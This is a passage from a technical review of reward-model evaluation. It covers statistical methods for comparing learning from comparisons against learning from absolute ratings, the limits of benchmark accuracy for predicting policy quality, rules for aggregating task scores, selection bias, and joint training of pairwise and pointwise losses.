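A hierarchical model estimates the differences on all tasks together. It assumes that the true differences follow a bell curve and estimates the curve's average and spread. It then pulls each task's estimate toward the average, more strongly when the data are noisy. If the results of Baur and colleagues had a standard error of 10 points, the lead of ratings in Acrobot would shrink from 24.8 points to 17.3. With a standard error of 17, it would shrink to 3.0. The spread is the most useful number here because it measures how much the advantage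 depends on the task, but six tasks are too few to estimate it well.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean for summarizing a method's performance across a set of tasks. To compute it, one puts all scores on a common scale, for example with 0 for a random player and 1 for a human, pools them across tasks and runs, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. For scores of 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 1.2 and 50, the ordinary mean is 6.7 and the interquartile mean is 0.55. The median is also robust to outliers, but estimating it reliably takes many more runs. In their study of 26 Atari games, it took 50 to 100 runs per game.

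To get a confidence interval, they resample the runs within each task, recompute the interquartile mean, and repeat this thousands of times. The interval is the middle 95% of the recomputed means, and it is reliable from about ten runs per task. They also report the probability that one method beats another on a randomly chosen task. For several published improvements, that probability was only 50% to 70%.

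None of these summaries can show that one method is better on some tasks and worse on others. If learning from comparisons gets a result of 1 on half the games and 0 on the rest, and learning from absolute scores gets the opposite, both have the same interquartile mean and each has a 50% chance of beating the other on a randomly chosen game. Researchers who want to know where each formulation works therefore have to report the difference on every task, with its interval.

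### Sampling error in benchmark accuracy

A benchmark is a sample of possible questions, so its scores have sampling error too. If we treat accuracy as a simple proportion, a score of 93% on RewardBench's 2,985 items has a standard error of √(0.93 × 0.07/2,985), or 0.47 percentage points, and a 95% interval of about 0.9 points either way. Wang and colleagues' regression and scaled Bradley–Terry models differed by 0.3 points, which is too little to show which model is better. The true standard error is probably a little larger, because the overall score gives equal weight to four categories of different sizes.

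Because both models judged the same items, a more sensitive test is to count only the items that one model got right and the other got wrong. A gap of 0.3 points is about nine items. If the models disagreed on 101 items, the split would be 55 to 46, which could easily happen by chance (p = 0.43). The nine-item lead would be significant only if they disagreed on about 17 items or fewer. So few disagreements seem unlikely, since each model made around 200 mistakes.

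Items that share a prompt add less information than the same number of independent items. RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark, has one correct answer and three incorrect ones for most prompts. For each of these prompts, *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) pairs the correct answer with each incorrect one and treats the three pairs as independent. But a model that underrates the correct answer may get all three pairs wrong. If the errors within a prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the three pairs give only as much information as 1.5 independent pairs.

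Scores for single skills are even noisier. RewardBench 2 has 160 prompts that test following precise instructions, so an accuracy of 40% on them has a standard error of 3.9 points.

### Does benchmark accuracy predict downstream performance?

The answer depends on how one uses the reward model. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions in math, coding, general knowledge and other areas. The quality of a model's picks correlated with its benchmark score at 0.87. This makes sense because the benchmark task, picking the best of four answers, is very similar.

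Training a policy gave a different result. The researchers used 17 reward models to train the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 score | Policy score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model lineage and similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same lineage, deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
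| Different lineage or different prompts | 5 | 65.8–72.6 | 49.2–56.4 | 54.5–58.5 |

In these figures, the correlation between benchmark score and policy score is 0.72 across all 17 models, but −0.72 without the three deliberately bad ones. The benchmark can therefore identify a very bad reward model, but among the decent ones, coming from the same lineage as the policy and having trained on similar prompts mattered more. A test of comparisons against absolute scores therefore also has to match the reward models on lineage and training prompts.

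The original RewardBench had a similar problem. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top reward models of the time, higher RewardBench scores were correlated with worse policies.

Part of the reason is that accuracy measures only the order of the rewards. Razin, Wang and colleagues prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy far more slowly than a very inaccurate one. This happens when the accurate model gives almost the same reward to all the answers the policy is likely to produce, so the policy gets little indication of how to change. Their lower bound on training time scales as the variance of those rewards to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the bound ten times larger.

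Normalizing the rewards doesn't help if a reward model separates good answers from terrible ones but barely distinguishes the answers the policy gives. Different policies tend to give different answers, so the best reward model for one may not be the best for another, and a result from a single starting policy may not hold for others.

Some ranking errors are also harmless or useful. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that a wrong reward for an answer the policy almost never gives has little effect. Too low a reward for a mediocre answer can speed up training, because it keeps the policy from settling on that answer. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, running each combination three times. They devised a version of accuracy that ignores errors unlikely to do harm. It usually predicted how much the policy improved better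 than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. Scores on RewardBench 2 were less predictive than accuracy on the prompts used in training.

These correlations are uncertain. With 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.8. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations with downstream results of 0.26 for picking the best answer and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.14 or less for two other benchmarks. All these values are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that they come from only six reward models. With six, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant.

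*From Coarse to Fine* (2026) calls its writing benchmark highly predictive of results in reinforcement learning, but its table has only two reward models that were used to train policies by the same method. A benchmark would rank two models correctly half the time by chance.

Lai and colleagues found a larger contrast between two judges that write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks, with 88.5 and 87.9 on RewardBench 2. Yet a policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. When RRM-32B picked the right answer on RewardBench 2, its reasons failed to match a reference explanation 37% of the time, compared with 20% for Qwen3-14B. Across about seven judges, ordinary accuracy correlated with policy performance at 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. Counting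 only verdicts with sound reasons raised the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.96. This measure can't be used on most reward models that output a single number, since they give no reasons.

A more accurate judge can train a worse policy. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer directly. The reasoning judges were more accurate at all five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but the direct judges trained better policies in seven of eight matched settings. A sign test on that 7-to-1 split gives a p-value of 0.07, and the settings are not fully independent because the same large language model rated all the stories. That model was trained on Reddit votes and agreed with 79% of the votes on new pairs of human-written stories. A smaller follow-up with a different model as the rater was inconclusive, so the reversal may partly reflect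 the first rater's biases.

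## How should one choose when tasks disagree?

A developer who finds that comparisons work better on some tasks and absolute scores on others can use one reward model for everything, choose a separate model for each task, or train a single model on both losses. Using one model for everything means deciding how much worse it can do on one task in exchange for doing better on another. Choosing a model for each task requires labels that none of the candidates were trained on. Training on both losses has often worked, but in some tests the combined model did worse than the better of the two models trained on a single loss.

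### One model for every task

The RewardBench results of Wang and colleagues show how much the choice of model depends on the rule for combining task scores. Regression scored higher than regular Bradley–Terry in Chat-Hard and Safety but lower in Chat and Reasoning. The table applies five rules to those two models and the scaled Bradley–Terry model. A model's shortfall in a category is the highest score among the three models minus its own score.

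| Rule | Regression | Regular Bradley–Terry | Scaled Bradley–Terry | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight mean | 93.0 | 91.5 | 92.7 | Regression |
| Lowest category score | 84.2 | 80.3 | 83.5 | Regression |
| Categories won | 2 | 1 | 1 | Regression |
| Largest shortfall | 2.1 | 4.1 | 1.9 | Scaled |
| Mean rank (1 is best) | 2.00 | 2.25 | 1.75 | Scaled |

A weighted mean is usually the best rule if the developer knows what people will use the model for. Regression leads regular Bradley–Terry by an average of 2.57 points in Chat, Chat-Hard and Safety, and trails it by 2.1 in Reasoning. If Reasoning has weight w and the other three categories share the rest equally, regression's lead is

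2.57 × (1 − w) − 2.1 × w

which reaches zero at a w of 0.55. With RewardBench's weight of 25%, regression leads by 1.4 points. For a math and coding assistant that gets 90% of its questions in Reasoning, regular Bradley–Terry leads by 1.6.

An average across tasks depends on the units as well as the weights. In Reasoning, regular Bradley–Terry makes half as many errors as regression (2.1% against 4.2%), but this changes the mean less than a cut in Chat-Hard errors from 19.7% to 15.8%. If one compares ratios instead, by taking the geometric mean of the four error rates, the models are practically tied at 5.60% for regular Bradley–Terry and 5.63% for regression. Raw returns on control tasks differ even more in size, so they need a common scale before averaging.

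Worst-case rules suit developers who can't risk a bad failure on any task. Comparing models by their lowest category score works poorly, though, because all three score lowest on Chat-Hard, so the other categories don't affect the choice. Comparing them by their largest shortfall avoids this problem because it accounts for difficulty.

Counting category wins treats a lead of 0.3 points the same as a lead of 4. It also penalizes models that resemble each other. For example, regular Bradley–Terry wins two categories when compared only with regression, but it loses one of them, Chat, when scaled Bradley–Terry is added to the comparison.

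Mean ranks have a related flaw. With only regression and regular Bradley–Terry in the comparison, each ranks first twice and they tie. Adding a third model breaks the tie, and the direction depends on which model it is:

| Third model | Mean rank of regression | Mean rank of regular Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| The combined model that scored 94.1 | 2.50 | 2.38 |

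The two original models are the same in every row. In Chat, the scaled model beats both and moves each down one place. In the other three categories it falls between them, so it moves regular Bradley–Terry down a place in Chat-Hard and Safety, and regression down a place only in Reasoning. The combined model beats both in every category except Chat, where it ties with regular Bradley–Terry for first, and the half-rank from that tie decides the order of the two original models.

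Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, show that adding other algorithms to a comparison can even create a significant difference between two that tie. In their example, algorithm A scores 50 on ten datasets and 80 on ten others, and B does the reverse, so they tie when compared alone. With three more algorithms in the pool, B's mean rank is 1.5 better than A's, and the usual test requires a difference of only 1.4 for significance.

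Including weaker variants of a new method can also inflate its lead in average rank. Suppose a new method has three such variants. When a rival wins a task, it finishes one place ahead of the new method. When the new method wins, its variants take the next three places and the rival finishes four places behind. If each wins half the tasks, the new method leads by an average of 1.5 ranks. Benavoli and colleagues recommend comparing each pair of methods with a test that uses only those two, so that other methods can't affect the result. For choosing a reward model, the weighted average of the differences between the two methods has the same advantage.

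### One model for each task

Choosing per task avoids the need for weights, but the developer has to know which task an input belongs to and have enough labels to choose well. The usual method is cross-validation:

1. Set aside some contexts for a final test.
2. Divide the remaining contexts into five groups, keeping all the answers to a prompt together.
3. Train every candidate on four groups and score it on the fifth. Repeat until each group has served once for scoring.
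4. Average the five scores and pick the best candidate.
5. Retrain that candidate on all five groups and score it once on the test contexts.

Lee and colleagues used this method in their simulation to choose how much of each loss to use:

loss = (1 − α) × pointwise loss + α × difference loss

They tried 21 values of α, from 0 (pure pointwise regression) to 1 (pure difference regression) in steps of 0.05. Each of the five groups had 40 of the 200 contexts. When there is no offset, the noise in two labels makes a perfect model's expected difference loss twice its expected pointwise loss, so they halved the difference loss.

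Keeping all of a prompt's answers in the same group matters because a model can learn the prompt's offset from some of them. If the others were in the scoring group, knowing the offset would raise the model's score without helping it on new prompts.

They scored every candidate by the difference loss, including those trained mostly on the pointwise loss. The held-out pointwise loss includes the offset, so it favors models whose predictions are distorted to fit it. In the earlier example, with rewards of 8 and 9 in one context and 2 and 3 in another, the line with the wrong slope had the lower pointwise error, and pointwise scoring would pick it again if new contexts followed the same pattern. Its squared error on differences is 10.24, compared with 0 for the line with the right slope. Apart from a constant due to noise, the held-out difference loss also measures the centered error that limits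 regret.

Wherever the data included some informative pairs, the chosen α gave regret close to that of the better pure method. This α leaned toward pointwise regression when there was no offset and moved to about 1 as the offset grew. The researchers also picked α by the true regret on 2,000 extra simulated contexts, which is impossible in practice, and those choices followed the same pattern.

Cross-validation failed when the behavior policy never took actions from both faces of the cube in the same context. Pointwise regression was then better at every offset tested, and cross-validation did worse than it by a margin that grew with the offset. No observed difference compared the two faces, so the held-out differences couldn't show which candidate had their relative value right. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, so the developer needs labels for the missing actions or some other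 reason to trust the absolute levels.

A good held-out score measures only the reward model. Metz and colleagues found that a reward model's agreement with the true reward poorly predicted the quality of the policy trained with it. When the goal is to train a policy, it is therefore safer to use held-out scores to narrow the candidates, then train a policy with each one that remains.

### Why the best score is too good

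The model with the highest score usually looks better than it is, because luck tends to have raised its score. Using regression for Chat-Hard and Safety and regular Bradley–Terry for Chat and Reasoning gives an average of 93.6 on the published scores, 0.6 points more than regression alone. But if two models were equally good in every category and their scores varied by a standard deviation of one point, picking the higher score in each category would add 0.56 points to the average without improving results on new data.

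Wang and colleagues selected on their test data more directly, by reporting each reward model's best RewardBench score from several tries. They also tried 28 distances for moving the weights to get from 93.7 to 94.1. Many of these variants are nearly the same model, so the selection bias is smaller than it would be with independent tries, but the 0.4-point gain still needs to be confirmed on new prompts.

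*Compote* (2026), on recommending items to users, is a good example of reporting results for every setting tried. The researchers added a second loss and tried six weights for it. The best weight raised their ranking measure from 1.82 to 1.91, a gain of 5%, but two of the six gave results below 1.82. The researchers concluded that the effect was about as large as the variation between weights, which a table with only the best weight would have hidden.

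The remedy is to test the final choice on data that wasn't used to make it. In their experiment with chatbot answers, Lee and colleagues split the 800 training prompts into 640 for fitting and 160 for choosing how strongly to penalize large weights. They chose the penalty separately for each method and number of answers, retrained on all 800 prompts, and only then used the 200 test prompts.

Testing on new prompts is enough if the model will face the same tasks, but a rule for choosing on future tasks needs a test on tasks that weren't used to find it. On the six tasks of Baur and colleagues, choosing the formulation for each task by averaging the results on the other five picks the worse one every time. When a grid task is left out, the other five favor ratings on average, and when a control task is left out, they favor comparisons. This happens partly because the overall average is almost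 even, so removing a result that favors the correct formulation tips it the other way. Still, it shows that an overall average predicts little about the next task.

The rule "comparisons for grids, ratings for control" matches the results on all six tasks, but only because it was based on those results. Testing it would require new grids and new control tasks, preferably with the same number of labels for both.

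### Training on both losses

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* describes SMORM, a model that learns from comparisons and ratings at the same time. A single language model converts each answer into a list of numbers, which two small output layers, or heads, take as input. One head outputs a single reward and is trained on pairs of answers with the Bradley–Terry loss. The other predicts ratings for several attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness, and is trained with squared error. The total loss is the sum of the two, and the pairs and ratings can come from different prompts.

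The researchers give two theoretical reasons to expect this to help. If the features that separate chosen from rejected answers also go with higher ratings, then after training

average attribute score ≥ c × Bradley–Terry score − ε

for constants c and ε. A high Bradley–Terry score therefore guarantees a minimum attribute score. This is weaker than it may sound. If c is 0.5 and ε is 1, Bradley–Terry scores of 4 and 2 guarantee attribute scores of at least 1 and 0, but the second answer could still have the higher attribute score.

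The other result is that, with large datasets, both heads should have lower squared error than if each were trained alone, because both datasets help to fit the shared part of the model. The proof assumes that the same shared features are right for both heads. If comparisons and ratings reflect different qualities, training on one could make the features worse for the other.

The table shows average RewardBench scores for each head, trained alone and jointly. The smaller setting used 40,000 pairs and the human ratings in HelpSteer2. The larger one used 400,000 pairs and UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by GPT-4.

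| Head | Base model | Setting | Alone | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | Gemma 2B | Larger | 68.2 | 72.8 |
| Bradley–Terry | Gemma 2B | Smaller | 64.2 | 71.0 |
| Attributes | Gemma 2B | Larger | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Attributes | Gemma 2B | Smaller | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Attributes | Mistral 7B | Larger | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Attributes | Mistral 7B | Smaller | 66.0 | 79.9 |

Joint training raised every average by 4.4 to 13.9 points, more than the benchmark's sampling error can explain. But the joint models also had more data, since a head trained alone saw only the pairs or only the ratings. The table can't show how much of the gain came from mixing the losses and how much from the extra labels.

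The averages also hide some losses. In the larger setting, the attribute head's score in Chat-Hard fell from 65.1 to 61.0 with Mistral and from 50.0 to 48.3 with Gemma. The joint Bradley–Terry head improved in Chat-Hard but reached only 45.5, which is worse than guessing. Overall, it beat the best of the other methods tested by 1.3 points in the larger setting and 1.5 in the smaller one, but some of those methods did much better in Reasoning.

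A 7-billion-parameter SMORM model scored 89.0, and a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same ratings scored 88.8. The gap is too small to rank them. Matching a model ten times the size is impressive, but the smaller model was also trained on 40,000 pairs that the larger one did not have.

Joint training also helped when the researchers trained policies. Answers kept improving with SMORM, whereas with the ordinary Bradley–Terry reward they improved at first and then got worse, even though the reward kept rising. The researchers measured quality with another reward model, so these results are weaker evidence of what people would prefer.

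*Reason Only When Needed* (2026) combines pointwise and pairwise losses differently to train a scorer that rates a line of reasoning from 0 to 1. The pointwise part is a Huber loss, which grows quadratically for small errors and linearly for large ones, so a single bad label has less influence. The pairwise part uses only pairs whose reference scores differ by more than a set margin, which leaves out near-ties.

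*Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (2026) combines two losses, squared error with a weight of 0.6 and a loss for predicting the exact grade with a weight of 0.4. Neither loss is pairwise, but the results are a useful warning that mixing losses may not improve ranking. The confidence intervals for the mixture and for each loss alone overlapped on all seven ranking measures. The researchers kept the mixture as a compromise between grading and ranking, and did not claim that it ranked candidates better.

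### When combining fails

Averaging the outputs of separately trained models is riskier than joint training. The SMORM researchers also trained a Bradley–Terry model and an attribute model separately and averaged their scores. When they used the average to pick the best of many answers to unfamiliar kinds of prompts, it did worse than the Bradley–Terry model alone, which they attribute to the attribute model being weaker.

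Averaging two reward models can give worse results than using the better one alone. Suppose their errors are independent, with variances of 1 and 9, and their rewards are on the same scale. The plain average has an error variance of (1 + 9)/4, or 2.5, compared with 1 for the better model. Weighting the better model by 0.9 and the other by 0.1 lowers the variance to 0.9. A plain average beats the stronger model only if the weaker model's error variance is less than three times as large. With Bradley–Terry scores, the developer also has to choose the scale, which changes how much each model counts.

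Metz and colleagues averaged six types of feedback. The average matched the best single type in HalfCheetah but was no better than the typical type in Walker2d. In preliminary tests, combining a few selected types worked better than combining all six.

Wang and colleagues found that training on ratings and then on choices worked, but reversing the order or using pairs converted from ratings did not. Regression took 24 node-hours and Bradley–Terry took 8 (a node is a machine with eight GPUs), so the two stages together use about four times as much compute as Bradley–Terry alone. The extra compute may be worthwhile if the second set of labels adds information, but there is little reason to expect a gain if it only repeats the first set in another form.

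### What to check before choosing

The choice depends partly on where the labels come from. If people gave only choices, there are no scores to regress on. If the labels are measurements, their absolute level may be worth learning. *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search* (2025), on programs that bid for advertising space, argues for using both losses because the quality of a series of bids has a real meaning and is comparable between series, while human scores can reflect each person's own standards. With human ratings, it is worth checking whether the same person rated all the answers to a prompt, because taking differences would then remove that person's leniency.

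One can measure how uneven the scale is by squaring each target's distance from the average and checking how much of the total comes from a few items. If they account for most of it, a model trained with squared error on the raw numbers will mostly fit those items. A bounded rating scale, a Huber loss or a comparison loss would reduce their influence, but difference regression would not.

Difference regression is worth trying when a pointwise model makes similar errors on different answers to the same prompt. A large spread in average reward between prompts is harmless if the model can predict it, so the check uses the errors that remain after fitting the model. For two answers to each held-out prompt, one multiplies the two prediction errors, averages the products over prompts, and divides by the mean squared error. If the errors are (2, 1), (−1, −2), (1, 2) and (−2, −1), every product is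 2 and the mean squared error is 2.5, so about 80% of the squared error is common to both answers. This shared error affects choices only if it has distorted how the model tells answers apart.

Difference regression needs answers to the same prompt that differ in what matters. Labeling some items twice shows how noisy the labels are. If labels within a context vary no more than this noise, their differences are mostly noise, and pointwise regression is the safer choice. A little real variation can be enough, though. In Lee and colleagues' simulation with a cross-face probability of 0.02, the true values within a context had a variance of only 0.08, against a noise variance of 0.25, and difference regression still did nearly as well as pointwise regression.

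The choice depends partly on whether the use needs a fixed threshold. Wang and colleagues recommend regression for filtering training data, because a developer can keep every answer with a predicted helpfulness of, say, 3 or more. They recommend Bradley–Terry models for training policies, where only the order of answers to the same prompt and the gaps between their scores matter. Su and colleagues, however, describe single-image scorers like theirs, which they train with a Bradley–Terry loss, as suitable for thresholds. Scoring one item at a time makes it possible to apply a threshold, but doesn't ensure that the threshold means the same thing for every prompt. A developer can check this by having people mark answers to many prompts as acceptable or not, then seeing whether the same threshold separates the two groups on every prompt. If it doesn't, subtracting the score of a reference answer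 to the same prompt removes the prompt-specific offset, but every prompt then needs a reference answer of known quality.
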